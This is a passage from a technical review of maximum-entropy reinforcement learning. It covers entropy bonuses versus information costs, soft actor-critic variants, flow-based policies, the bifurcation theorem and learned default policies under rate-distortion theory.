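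In a one-shot problem, this makes no difference. Over several steps, an A3C-type agent is rewarded for randomness in its current action but not in later ones. If it can adjust its policy separately in each state, it settles at a policy proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q is that policy's ordinary action value, without entropy bonuses. Soft actor-critic replaces Q with the soft action value, which includes future entropy.

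The machine shows the size of the difference at τ = 0.1:

| Agent | Probability of gentle running |
|---|---|
| Information cost in the value function | 80.0% |
| Entropy only in the policy gradient | 81.4% |
| Entropy bonus in the value function | 84.3% |

Future information costs make a working machine less attractive, as before. With the bonus, the operator expects a reward for randomness in the working state but none in the broken state, which allows only one action. The ordering comes from the unequal number of actions, the case in which the entropy bonus and the information cost differ. An operator whose entropy term appears only in the gradient ignores both future effects.

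Some recent algorithms presented as maximum-entropy methods also leave the entropy of later steps out of their value estimates. Luo and colleagues, following earlier work on flexible policies, train the critic on plain rewards and use entropy only to update the actor. They therefore train the actor toward the Boltzmann policy of the plain values, which generally differs from the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy over the whole run.

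### Soft Q-learning as a policy gradient

Soft Q-learning adjusts values and policy gradients adjust probabilities, yet Schulman, Chen and Abbeel proved in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) that their updates can coincide. The argument is easiest to follow with a single state. Let a network with weights θ produce values Q(a), and define V = τ log Σ ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ). The Boltzmann policy π then satisfies

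Q(a) = V + τ log(π(a)/ρ(a))

The network thus specifies a value and a policy at once. Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error ½(Q(a) − r)² for actions drawn from π. Its average gradient is the average of (Q(a) − r) ∇Q(a), where ∇Q(a) = ∇V + τ∇log π(a). In the product, any constant multiplied by ∇log π(a) averages to zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The remaining terms are

−τ ∇[Σ π(a) r(a) − τ KL(π‖ρ)] + ∇ ½(V − J)²

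Here J is the free energy of the current policy, and it is held constant in the second gradient. Descending along the first term raises the free energy, so that term is a policy gradient with an information cost. The second term moves the estimate V towards J, as the critic does in an actor-critic method.

As a numerical check, suppose there are two actions with rewards 1 and 0, τ = 0.5, a uniform default, and both Q values at 0. The squared-error gradient is (−0.5, 0), since only the first Q value is wrong. The policy-gradient term is (−0.25, 0.25), which moves probability from the second action to the first. The value term is (−0.25, −0.25), which raises both estimates. The two terms sum to (−0.5, 0), which equals the squared-error gradient.

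With several steps, r + γV(s′) replaces the reward, and the update treats this target as fixed. Since V is a soft value, the matching policy gradient includes later information costs, unlike the usual A3C update. The equality also requires actions sampled from the current policy. With actions from a replay buffer, the average of ∇log π(a) is generally not zero, so the cancellation fails. The result therefore links soft Q-learning to on-policy policy-gradient methods but doesn't extend exactly to soft actor-critic, which uses a replay buffer.

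### Flow-based and diffusion policies

Several groups have replaced soft actor-critic's Gaussian policy with generative models of the kind used for images. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an action remains. A flow-based policy learns a velocity v(s, a, t) that carries a noise sample to an action as t runs from 0 to 1. Both can represent action distributions with several peaks, but each action requires repeated passes through a network.

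Fitting a flow to the Boltzmann policy would normally require samples from that policy, which the agent doesn't have. In *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead draw actions from the current policy and weight each in proportion to exp(Q/τ) divided by its probability under the current policy. They prove an upper bound on the expected squared distance between the learned distribution and the Boltzmann policy, which shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of samples. The proof assumes that the flow can represent the Boltzmann policy exactly and that training finds the best fit. Their case study uses linear dynamics and quadratic costs, for which the best soft policy is Gaussian, so it tests whether the method learns the correct policy more than whether it can represent complicated ones.

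Entropy is also hard to compute, because the algorithm requires log π(a|s) and a flow has no simple density. Along the path from noise to action, the log-density changes at a rate equal to minus the sum of ∂vᵢ/∂aᵢ over action dimensions, where v is the flow's velocity. Integrating this rate gives the exact log-density but takes many evaluations. Dong and colleagues train an extra network to predict the average rate over a stretch of the path. They also train the policy to predict average velocities, so it can go from noise to action in two steps.

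On five walking and running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, returns were normalized so that their full method scored 1.00. A diffusion baseline without their changes scored 0.52. Adding average velocities raised the score to 0.77, then adding the density network raised it to 0.91, and a better scheme for weighting samples brought it to 1.00. Their method took 0.46 milliseconds to generate an action, compared with 0.15 for soft actor-critic, 0.97 for a 16-step diffusion policy called DIME, and 1.56 for MaxEntDP, which takes 20 steps. The improvement guarantee of soft policy iteration doesn't carry over directly, because their training loss generally has a different minimum from the KL divergence if the flow can't represent the Boltzmann policy. They assume that the two minima are close together.

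*Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of a method, FLAME. FLAME-R uses an ordinary flow, and FLAME-M uses average velocities. The paper's MuJoCo comparison includes TD3, which learns a single action for each state without an entropy term. The returns below are means and standard deviations over five training runs.

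| Method | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 11,380 ± 475 | 4,623 ± 49 | −30.5 ± 0.2 |
| TD3 | 7,942 ± 569 | 5,824 ± 257 | −26.2 ± 2.1 |
| Best diffusion policy | 11,166 ± 164 | 6,324 ± 210 | −30.7 ± 1.1 |
| FLAME-R | 11,945 ± 461 | 6,987 ± 65 | −30.1 ± 0.7 |
| FLAME-M | 10,600 ± 1,003 | 6,301 ± 106 | −22.7 ± 1.3 |

On Humanoid, FLAME-R's return is 51% higher than soft actor-critic's but only 20% higher than TD3's. TD3's policy is even simpler than soft actor-critic's Gaussian, so the Gaussian shape can't explain the whole gap. The lead on HalfCheetah is about as large as the spread between runs. Li and colleagues also report −67.3 for soft actor-critic on a reaching task where PPO gets −6.9 and TD3 gets −3.6, so at least that baseline probably had a faulty setting. In their timings, FLAME-M takes 0.085 milliseconds per action and soft actor-critic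 takes 0.037.

These returns don't measure how close a policy is to the Boltzmann policy. Small tests with known targets give more direct evidence. When Li and colleagues trained agents with four symmetric goals, soft actor-critic settled on one goal, while both versions of FLAME reached all four. The new policies thus restore an ability that soft Q-learning had but that was lost with the Gaussian policy. If the four peaks are equal and well separated, covering all of them removes up to 1.39 nats of divergence from the Boltzmann policy. FLAME without its entropy term also settled on one goal, so a flexible policy shape isn't enough by itself.

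Luo and colleagues train an actor that generates each action in a single pass, without calculating a density. They move sampled actions up the gradient of Q with a small step size η, add noise with variance 2τη, and train the actor to reproduce the resulting distribution. With a fixed critic and exact fitting, the actor converges to the Boltzmann policy as the number of repetitions grows and η approaches zero. On five MuJoCo tasks, their method had the highest average normalized return of 14 methods, and the highest return on two of the tasks. It took 0.15 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.36 for the method of Dong and colleagues on the same hardware.

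In a two-dimensional example with a Gaussian target, Luo and colleagues came within 0.0004 nats of the Boltzmann policy with a step size of 0.005. Their formula for this example implies that the variance in the narrower direction would be five times too large at a step size of 0.1, which they use on the MuJoCo robot tasks. The error on those tasks could be smaller or larger, because it depends on how sharply the trained critic curves and on how far each update moves the actor.

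At test time, Dong and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both draw ten actions and take the one with the highest estimated Q, so their reported returns come from a less random policy than the one they trained. For continuous actions without ties, the best-of-ten policy diverges from the trained policy by ln 10 − 0.9 = 1.40 nats, about as much as a policy that covers one of four equal peaks diverges from one that covers all four.

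## How the entropy term changes which policy is best

An agent with an entropy term does not maximize reward alone, so even perfect training can leave it with a policy that earns less reward than the best one. One cause is the constant τ log|A|, which an entropy bonus contains and an information cost does not. It affects decisions when episodes (separate attempts at a task) can differ in length, or when some states offer more actions than others. The other cause, present in both forms of the objective, is the penalty for concentrating on a small part of the action range.

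### The constant as a payment for delay

Suppose that τ = 1 and that an agent can either stop, for a reward of 0, or continue to one more step, where it chooses between two interchangeable actions that each give a reward of −0.5. With an information cost and a uniform default, the extra step is worth −0.5, because choosing uniformly between the two actions has no information cost. With an entropy bonus, the same random choice adds log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the extra step is worth +0.19. The agent with the information cost continues 38% of the time, and the agent with the entropy bonus continues 55% of the time. If the extra step had ten interchangeable actions, the first figure would still be 38%, but the second would rise to 86%.

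In the earlier one-state example with rewards of 1 and 0, the entropy-bonus value was 13.13 at τ = 1, although no policy can earn more than 10. An agent that relied on this value would turn down a single payment of 12 to leave the task. The bounded agent's value is 6.20, so it would accept a payment of 6.50 and give up 7.31 in reward. That is a good trade if leaving really saves it 1.11 in information costs, but no comparable benefit justifies turning down the 12.

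*Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) shows that the agent favours states with many actions. In one example, the agent can end the task directly or pass through a second state with n actions, and all routes earn the same reward. The second state has a soft value of τ log n, so at any temperature τ the agent chooses uniformly among the routes and takes the direct one with probability 1/(n + 1). With an information cost, that probability would be ½ for every n.

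Loops make the problem worse. In another of their examples, a state has one exit and n actions that lead back to the same state, and every move has the same cost. If the cost is 1, τ is 0.4 and there is no discounting, the agent leaves with probability 1 − n exp(−2.5) at each step, which is 92% with one loop and 1.5% with twelve. With thirteen loops, the entropy bonus for choosing among them exceeds the cost of a move, so the soft value is infinite and the agent never leaves. An agent with an information cost would leave with probability 92% at each step with twelve or thirteen loops.

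Mohammadpour and colleagues saw a similar result on a grid with a variable number of dimensions, where each step had a penalty of 1, τ was 0.4 and the discount factor was 0.99. An agent in n dimensions has 2n moves, so the bonus per step can reach 0.4 × log 12 = 0.99 in six dimensions, just below the penalty, and 1.06 in seven, just above it. Soft Q-learning took a very long time to reach the goal in more than six dimensions.

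They fix this by dividing the entropy in each state by its maximum, log n, which limits the entropy bonus in any state to τ. In the example with two kinds of route, the agent then takes the direct one with probability ⅓ for any n. The number of actions no longer matters, but the agent still receives a bonus for delay, so their guarantee of finite values without discounting requires the reward at every step to be below −τ.

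They also tested the remedy on a task in which the agent assembles a molecule from fragments, and the number of possible additions depends on what it has built so far. Ordinary soft Q-learning favoured molecules with many possible continuations. The corrected version had a higher median reward throughout training and also outperformed a generative flow network, a method designed to sample varied molecules in proportion to their predicted quality.

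With continuous actions, the entropy term can change sign during training. A new agent with a nearly uniform policy receives a bonus at every step, which can encourage it to prolong the episode. Once its policy reaches soft actor-critic's usual entropy target of −1 nat per action dimension, it loses τ per dimension at every step, which gives it a reason to end the episode early.

### Removing entropy from the critic

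*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls this effect "reward inflation" and tests two changes to soft actor-critic. SACLite removes entropy from the critic's targets but keeps it in the actor's update, as A3C does. SACZero keeps entropy in the critic but subtracts its moving average, so the bonus averages about zero.

Their simplest test is a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 per step, and finishes only when it reaches the right end. Only the top tenth of the action range moves it right. At a fixed temperature of 0.2, a uniform policy earns an entropy bonus of 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 per step by never finishing. Soft actor-critic made almost no progress, while both variants learned the task. An agent with an information cost at the same temperature would also have a reason to finish. It would lose at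 most 2.04 by making four deliberate moves right, including 0.46 per move for information, but would lose 5 by wandering forever at their discount factor of 0.99.

With automatic temperature tuning, soft actor-critic did learn to finish, but it needed more experience than the variants. When Yu and colleagues changed the task so that reaching the right end no longer ended the episode, all three versions did equally well. The theory predicts this, because every policy then collects the constant for the same length of time.

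In a more striking example, a two-legged walking robot could earn up to 300 for reaching a distant goal and would lose 100 if it fell, which also ended the episode. Soft actor-critic learned to do the splits and stay there, collecting the entropy bonus until the time limit. This behaviour appeared after about a million steps. Automatic tuning removed most of the bonus soon afterwards, but the robot was still doing the splits at two million steps. The early effects of the temperature can therefore persist after it becomes small.

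Yu and colleagues compared the three versions on 26 simulated control tasks. On four standard MuJoCo locomotion tasks, the results were nearly the same. On eight tasks from the DeepMind control suite, SACLite was much better than soft actor-critic on three and about equal on the others. Soft actor-critic also did much worse than SACLite when a robot arm had to push a box or pick it up and place it, although these tasks have no terminal state, so a fixed bonus would not change their best policy.

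Yu and colleagues offer two explanations for the robot-arm results. Automatic tuning keeps changing the average bonus, so the critic has to track a moving target. The bonus may also favour states where the policy is random over states that matter for the task. SACZero removes the changing average, and it closed the gap with SACLite on the pushing task, which supports the first explanation. It remained clearly worse than SACLite on the pick-and-place task, where the bonus probably obscured the task reward. Starting from a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1 helped on some tasks but hurt one of the variants on others. Yu and colleagues present this as a hidden drawback of entropy in the critic, and say explicitly that they are not arguing against the maximum-entropy objective.

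Earlier evidence pointed weakly the other way. According to Yu and colleagues, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel compared the two uses of entropy on six Atari games and found that including it in the values was as good or possibly better. A larger Atari test has since favoured removing it from them. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) tested a discrete-action version of soft actor-critic on 20 games. With automatic tuning, it performed poorly until they removed entropy from the critic. It then scored 0.92 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, compared with 0.78 for deep Q-learning and 0.68 for PPO.

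With a fixed temperature tuned to each game, Asad and colleagues got good results both with and without entropy in the critic. When they removed entropy from the actor as well, this algorithm's score fell to about zero. Some related algorithms worked without any entropy term, but they limit how far the policy moves at each update and needed ten actor updates where one had been enough.

Asad and colleagues also prove convergence guarantees for agents that use different amounts of entropy in the actor and the critic. If only the actor uses entropy, the guarantee allows an error proportional to τ log|A|, which disappears when the amounts match. The actor-only version's better game scores are compatible with this weaker guarantee because the error is a distance from the best *soft* value, while the scores measure plain reward.

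An entropy term can still hurt performance when it is left out of the values. *TRE* (2026) compares language models trained by PPO with and without a mild entropy term that appears only in the policy's loss. The term helped when responses were short and hurt when they were long. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) attributes such failures to the many near-zero probabilities in a large vocabulary, which an entropy term raises at every token. Longer responses are then more likely to include a nonsense token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, at least one will appear in about 5% of 50-token answers and 63% of 1,000-token answers.

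### The price of precision

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a toy problem in which the constant plays no part. The agent takes two actions, each a number from −1 to 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other first action leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that maximizes only reward goes to the good state and then chooses an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

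The target covers a tenth of the range, so hitting it reliably requires a departure of ln 10 = 2.30 nats from a uniform default. At τ = 1, the good state therefore has a soft value of 1 − 2.30 = −1.30. The bad state requires no precision and is worth −1, so the agent prefers it even though it always fails there. Replacing the penalty for departing from the default with an entropy bonus adds ln 2 to both values and leaves the preference unchanged. Success earns 2 more than failure, so the good state becomes the better choice when τ drops below 2/2.30 = 0.87.

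At τ = 1 the exact soft-optimal policy is less one-sided than this suggests. After discounting by 0.99, it chooses the bad state 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that soft actor-critic went there almost every time, while PPO learned to choose the good state. Part of the difference between soft actor-critic and the exact policy comes from using a Gaussian. The penalty for a miss is 21, so a Gaussian aimed at the target has to be much narrower than the target to keep its tails inside. It therefore gives up more entropy than hitting the target requires. Even with the values that Zhang and colleagues calculated for the trained Gaussian policies, a Boltzmann policy would choose the bad state only 77% of the time. The rest of the difference must come from the Gaussian shape of the first choice or from training.

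SACLite would do better on this problem. Its critic gives the good state its plain value, which is almost exactly 1 because the soft policy there practically never misses. At the same temperature, the best policy of this type would choose the good state 88% of the time, compared with 43% for the soft-optimal policy.

For an agent with an information cost, the reward lost in this way is at most τ times the discounted information that the best plain policy uses, by the same argument as for the bias bound. In the toy problem, that policy uses ln 2 nats for the first choice and ln 10 nats for the second, or 3.0 nats in total before discounting. At τ = 1, the agent loses 1.14 on average.

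### The bifurcation theorem

Zhang and colleagues generalize the toy problem in a theorem. For any Markov decision process with continuous actions, any state s, and any distribution over the actions in s, one can extend the process so that this distribution becomes the soft-optimal policy in s, without changing the optimal policy in any other original state. A suitable choice of rewards also preserves the plain-optimal policy. Applying the extension to every state can leave the soft-optimal policy with the value of the worst policy in the original process, while the best plain policy keeps its value.

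The construction places a new state between s and each state that can follow it. One interval of actions in the new state, of width w₁, leads on to the original next state with action value Q₁. Another interval, of width w₂, ends the episode with action value Q₂. The soft value of the new state is

V = τ log(w₁ exp(Q₁/τ) + w₂ exp(Q₂/τ))

When w₁ is small and Q₂ is very low, only a narrow range of actions in the new state avoids Q₂, which reduces V. Widening the intervals increases V. By choosing the widths and the final reward, one can give each new state any soft value, and these values determine the soft-optimal policy in s.

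The proof therefore relies on both distortions. A narrow gate lowers the value through the penalty for precision, whereas a wide interval raises it through the constant. With an information cost and a uniform default, only the fraction of the range that each interval occupies would matter, so a new state could never be worth more than the better of its two outcomes. Narrow gates in front of the good options in s could still make the agent prefer a bad one, but they would also lower the soft value of s, which might change the agent's behaviour in earlier states.

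The theorem is compatible with the limit on lost reward, because the information needed to pass a gate grows without bound as the gate narrows. For a fixed task, lowering τ still brings an agent with an information cost arbitrarily close to the best plain reward, provided that policies using finite information can get that close. The theorem doesn't establish how common narrow gates are in practice.

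### Soft actor-critic and PPO on six tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested for the effect in six simulated control tasks by comparing soft actor-critic with τ = 0.2 to PPO without an entropy term. PPO did better at steering a vehicle at high speed along a curved path, flying a quadrotor by setting the speed of each rotor, and controlling a small four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic did better at swinging up and balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall, and making a one-legged robot hop.

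To examine the failures, they trained a second critic on plain rewards, using the data soft actor-critic had collected. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, this critic gave high values only to a small region of actions that would brake and steer the vehicle back. PPO had learned such an action. The entropy term led the soft critic to prefer an action that took the vehicle further off course, towards states where the policy was more random, even though the data contained enough information to identify the right action.

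The same preference for more random states was useful elsewhere. PPO got closer to the goal with each step until it stopped in front of the wall, and its policy became too narrow to find a way around. Soft actor-critic's preference led it towards the ends of the wall. On the hopping task, soft actor-critic leaned forward in a way to which the plain critic assigned a low value at that stage of training, and this led to faster hopping later.

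Zhang and colleagues then built an adaptive variant, SAC-AdaEnt, that trains a soft critic and a plain critic together. For each state, it samples several actions and measures the similarity between the two critics' values for them. If the similarity is below a threshold, the actor uses the plain values. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations, including those for soft Q-learning with and without the same modification.

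| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, τ = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic τ | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

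The quadrotor result is the strongest evidence that entropy in the values caused the failure, because the adaptive variant roughly halved the loss and made it much more consistent. On the vehicle task, the improvement is about as large as the spread within each method. The similarity measure is also crude, because the cosine of the angle between the two lists can be close to 1 even if the critics disagree about the best action. For the lists (−100, −101) and (−101, −100), it is 0.99995. Zhang and colleagues offer the variant as a test of their explanation and say it would be hard to scale. Their results don't include SACLite, so they don't show whether switching between critics is better than always using the plain one.

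Soft actor-critic and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so comparing them can't by itself show what caused the failures. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) attributes soft actor-critic's problems with legged robots to badly scaled initial exploration, incorrect critic targets when a time limit cuts an episode short, and slow propagation of rewards. Its method corrects these faults and keeps the entropy bonus. Automatic temperature tuning improved stability and final performance.

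Entropy can also make learning fail even when the best soft policy is a good one. In an experiment in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the stored data covered only part of the action range. Raising the temperature to 0.15 spread the policy over the whole range, including actions on which the critic had no data. The critic overestimated some of these actions, and the policy shifted toward them until it no longer earned the real reward. More data could correct this kind of error, but it would not change the result in the toy problem, where the best soft policy favors the bad state even when every value is exact.

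### When avoiding precision is right

The agent in the toy problem is making a mistake only if the information cost isn't real. Suppose hitting the target requires computation, energy or attention worth 2.30 units of reward. Going to the good state then gives a net reward of −1.30, so accepting the certain loss of 1 is better. PPO's solution would be wrong for this agent because it ignores the information cost. A driver makes the same kind of choice when they take the motorway because a shorter mountain road would demand constant concentration.

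If the entropy term is only a training device, the preference for the bad state is an error, and removing the randomness after training doesn't correct it. Developers often deploy the centre of a trained Gaussian, or the best of several sampled actions. In the toy problem, the centre of the trained first choice lies on the side that leads to the bad state, so the deployed agent would fail every time, even though the information cost it was trained to avoid no longer applies.

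Some agents, such as a robot with unreliable motors, are unavoidably random but incur no penalty for precision. A critic trained on plain rewards is appropriate for this robot if the training data include the motor noise, because the robot's misses already lower the value of states that require accuracy. Adding an information cost would penalize those states twice.

A limit on information can also lead to a different choice than a fixed penalty per nat. The best plain policy in the toy problem uses 3.0 nats over two decisions, an average of 1.5. Soft actor-critic's usual target allows 1.69 nats per action dimension, so an agent with this limit could follow that policy. With exact tuning, the temperature would fall until the agent chose the good state. An agent with spare capacity should therefore accept the precise task, even though an agent that loses 1 unit of reward for every nat should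 refuse it.

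## Default policies that are learned

In the toy problem where soft actor-critic avoided a narrow target, an action of −0.05 leads to the good state and also hits the target there. An agent could take this action out of habit, without checking which state it is in. Under a uniform default, always acting between −0.1 and 0 has an information cost of ln 20 = 3.00 nats per decision. If the default has adapted to the habit, the same behaviour has no information cost.

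### The average policy as default

Suppose the agent meets state s with frequency p(s) and follows a policy π(a|s). Its average policy over states is

π̄(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s)

For a default ρ(a) that doesn't depend on the state, log(π/ρ) splits into log(π/π̄) + log(π̄/ρ). The second part depends only on the action, so averaging over states and actions gives

Σ p(s) KL(π(·|s)‖ρ) = Σ p(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π̄) + KL(π̄‖ρ)

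The last term is zero when ρ equals π̄ and positive otherwise, so the average policy is the best state-independent default. The remaining cost is the mutual information between states and actions, I(S;A), also called policy complexity. It equals the entropy of the average policy minus the policy's average entropy across states. It measures how much an observer who sees only the agent's actions learns about its states.

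Suppose there are two actions, one of which is right in 90% of states and the other in the rest. Three policies then have the following costs in nats per decision:

| Policy | Uniform default | Learned default |
|---|---|---|
| Right action in every state | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Always the common action | 0.693 | 0 |
| Coin toss in every state | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always takes the common action has the same information cost as one that acts correctly in every state if the default is uniform, but has no information cost if the default is learned. The 0.325 nats under the learned default are the information cost of telling the two kinds of state apart.

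### Rate-distortion theory and the Blahut–Arimoto iteration

Minimizing mutual information for a given level of reward is the central problem of rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies lossy compression. A compressed photograph uses fewer bits if the viewer accepts some errors. For the agent, the state corresponds to the original photograph, the action to the compressed copy, and the lost reward to the distortion. Economists use the same mathematics under the name "rational inattention".

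In the example, suppose the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. An agent that ignores its state loses 0.10 per decision on average. Reducing the loss to 0.05 takes at least 0.127 nats, and removing the rest takes another 0.199, so the last few errors take the most information to eliminate. These figures are lower bounds on the information a real device would have to transmit. Compression reaches them only by encoding many states together, whereas an agent usually has to act on each state as it comes.

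The best policy and the best default depend on each other. The Blahut–Arimoto iteration finds both by alternating between them:

1. Start with a default that gives every action some probability, such as the uniform one.
2. In each state, compute the Boltzmann policy, π(a|s) ∝ ρ(a) exp(Q(s, a)/τ).
3. Replace the default with the average policy, ρ(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the default stops changing.

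For the example with τ = 0.25, the first few rounds are:

| Default probability of the common action | Errors in common states | Errors in rare states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.886 | 0.24% | 12.4% |
| 0.910 | 0.18% | 15.7% |
| 0.914 | 0.17% | 16.3% |
| 0.915 (limit) | 0.17% | 16.5% |

The overall error rate is 1.8% at both the start and the end, so the agent earns the same average reward of 0.982. Its information cost falls from 0.603 to 0.235 nats because it now makes most of its mistakes in the rare states. Above τ = 0.455, telling the states apart isn't worth the information cost, so the learned default converges to the common action, which earns 0.9 at no information cost. With a uniform default, an agent at τ = 0.5 earns only 0.881 and has an information cost of 0.328 nats.

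Steps 2 and 3 each maximize the same average free energy, one over policies and the other over defaults, so it never falls. It has no local maximum below the global one, because relative entropy is convex in the pair of distributions it compares. Tishby and Polani use this convexity in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* to establish unique solutions. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) prove in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* that, for any fixed set of state values and a uniform starting default, the free energy after M rounds is within τ log|A|/M of its maximum. The starting default has to give every action a nonzero probability, because step 2 multiplies by ρ(a) and can't restore an action whose probability is zero.

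### What breaks when decisions come in sequence

In a sequential problem, the state values change too. Each sweep of soft value iteration brings any two estimates of these values closer together if the default policy is fixed, but it can move them further apart if the default is learned.

When states share a learned default, the agent can't update one state at a time, because the default depends on the policy in every state. For example, suppose two states are equally frequent and τ = 5. In the first, action A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and in the second the values are reversed. By symmetry, the best default gives both actions equal probability, and each state has a soft value of 0.525. Suppose also that A leads to a third state, where the agent has no choice to make. If the estimated value of that state rises by 0.111 and γ = 0.9, A becomes worth 0.1 more in both of the first two states.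 At this temperature, that advantage makes it best to ignore the state and always take A. The second state's value then falls to 0.1, a drop of 0.425, which is nearly four times the change in the estimate.

A second difficulty is that the policy determines which states the agent visits, and therefore the weights p(s). Tishby and Polani note that mutual information is convex in the policy when the state frequencies are fixed. When the frequencies change with the policy, this result no longer rules out several stable solutions.

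For example, a worker chooses each morning between two sites. At the first, pushing a lever left earns 1 per step and pushing it right earns nothing. At the second, pushing right earns 1.1 and pushing left earns nothing. Let τ = 0.5, and ignore the information cost of the morning choice. If the worker's default is to push left 99% of the time, the first site is worth 1.00 per step and the second only 0.04. The worker goes to the first site and pushes left all day, which reinforces the default. With the opposite default, the second site is worth 1.10 and the first 0.03, so the worker goes to the second site and reinforces that default instead. A worker who starts with the left default therefore keeps it, even though the right default would earn more.

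Leibfried and Grau-Moya avoid the second difficulty by fixing p(s) in advance, as Tishby and Polani had done. The default is then the policy averaged over these assumed state frequencies, which may differ from how often the agent actually visits each state. They prove that the Blahut–Arimoto rounds within one sweep of value iteration converge, but for the sweeps themselves they report only that the values settled in a 16 × 16 grid world. At high temperatures in that test, the values approach those of acting at random if the default is uniform, and those of the best policy that ignores the state if the default is learned.

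*Finite State Markov Decision Processes with Transfer Entropy Costs* (2017) handles the state frequencies more directly. It penalizes transfer entropy, the information that flows from states to actions beyond what earlier actions reveal. Its algorithm alternates a forward pass, which computes how often each state occurs under the current policy, with a backward pass, which updates the values. Any policy it converges to satisfies the necessary conditions for an optimum, but in a problem like the worker's, an inferior habit may satisfy them too.

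### Experiments with a learned default

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, added a learned default to soft Q-learning. Their algorithm, MIRL, moves the default a small step towards the current policy after each action:

ρ(a) ← (1 − η) ρ(a) + η π(a|s)

The soft value in the learning target uses this default. When the agent explores at random, it also draws its action from the default rather than uniformly. The temperature falls as learning progresses, so the information cost shapes early learning more than the final policy.

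In a 3 × 20 corridor with the goal at the right end, MIRL learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and soft Q-learning with a uniform default. In an 8 × 8 grid where the agent had to move left exactly once, MIRL did about as well as the other two, so the low default probability of moving left did no visible harm.

The larger test used 19 Atari games, with 50 million training steps on each. The scores below are percentages, where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100.

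| Game | Deep Q-learning | Soft Q-learning | MIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up N Down | 183 | 231 | 394 |
| Seaquest | 22 | 36 | 65 |
| Star Gunner | 653 | 681 | 575 |
| Alien | 102 | 51 | 40 |
| Mean of 19 games | 356 | 389 | 413 |
| Median of 19 games | 167 | 231 | 330 |

MIRL had the highest score on 11 games, soft Q-learning on five and deep Q-learning on three. These scores come from each agent's best moment in training, a measure that Grau-Moya and colleagues call not very robust. The learning curves show that MIRL also learned faster, reaching soft Q-learning's final median score in about half the steps and deep Q-learning's in about a fifth.

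To test whether better exploration alone explained the gain, they also ran soft Q-learning with MIRL's exploration rule on eight of the games. This helped slightly but left most of the gap, which suggests that the learned default helped mainly by improving the value estimates. They also expect MIRL to fail when an action is essential once but usually brings a large penalty, because the action's default probability may become so small that the agent never discovers its use. Mixing in some uniform exploration might prevent this.

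For continuous actions, Leibfried and Grau-Moya developed MIRACLE, a version of soft actor-critic with a learned default. An extra network takes random noise, but not the state, as input and is trained to produce actions like the agent's recent ones. The algorithm estimates the default density of an action by averaging the network's output density over 20 noise samples.

Leibfried and Grau-Moya tested MIRACLE and soft actor-critic on eight MuJoCo tasks with ten runs each, using the same code and temperature for both, and published learning curves rather than a table of scores. MIRACLE did consistently better on the simpler tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. Results on the harder tasks were mixed, with the clearest gain on the four-legged Ant. Judged by the best return reached so far in training, MIRACLE was clearly ahead on five of the eight tasks. In one of the ten Ant runs, performance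 began to collapse after about 800,000 steps. Leibfried and Grau-Moya attribute the mixed results to the default policy favouring actions close to past ones, which may not be the best actions. The experiment does not show how MIRACLE would compare with a soft actor-critic that tunes its temperature automatically.

*Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (2020) uses a simpler default for continuous control, a Gaussian whose mean and variance track those of the agent's actions. A Gaussian can't represent an average policy with two peaks, which can arise when the agent steers hard left in some states and hard right in others. By the identity above, any mismatch between the average policy π̄ and the default ρ adds KL(π̄‖ρ) to the information cost.

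More recently, *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* studied the information cost itself rather than using it to speed up learning. The experiment trained agents on two small grids with deadly squares and varied the penalty per nat from 0 to 5. Agents with more complex policies earned higher returns. When the penalty was high, the policy stayed close to the default in most of the grid and departed from it mainly near hazards and the goal.

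In the same work, each agent then went through 20 versions of a grid, with 100 episodes on each. With a low information penalty, the return dropped sharply after each change. With a higher penalty, the drop was smaller, but the agent eventually reached a lower return. Part of the apparent stability came from slow learning, because agents with a very high penalty were still improving when the grid changed. These agents used tables of values and saw the full state, so the trade-off may differ in larger systems.

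### Defaults that see part of the state

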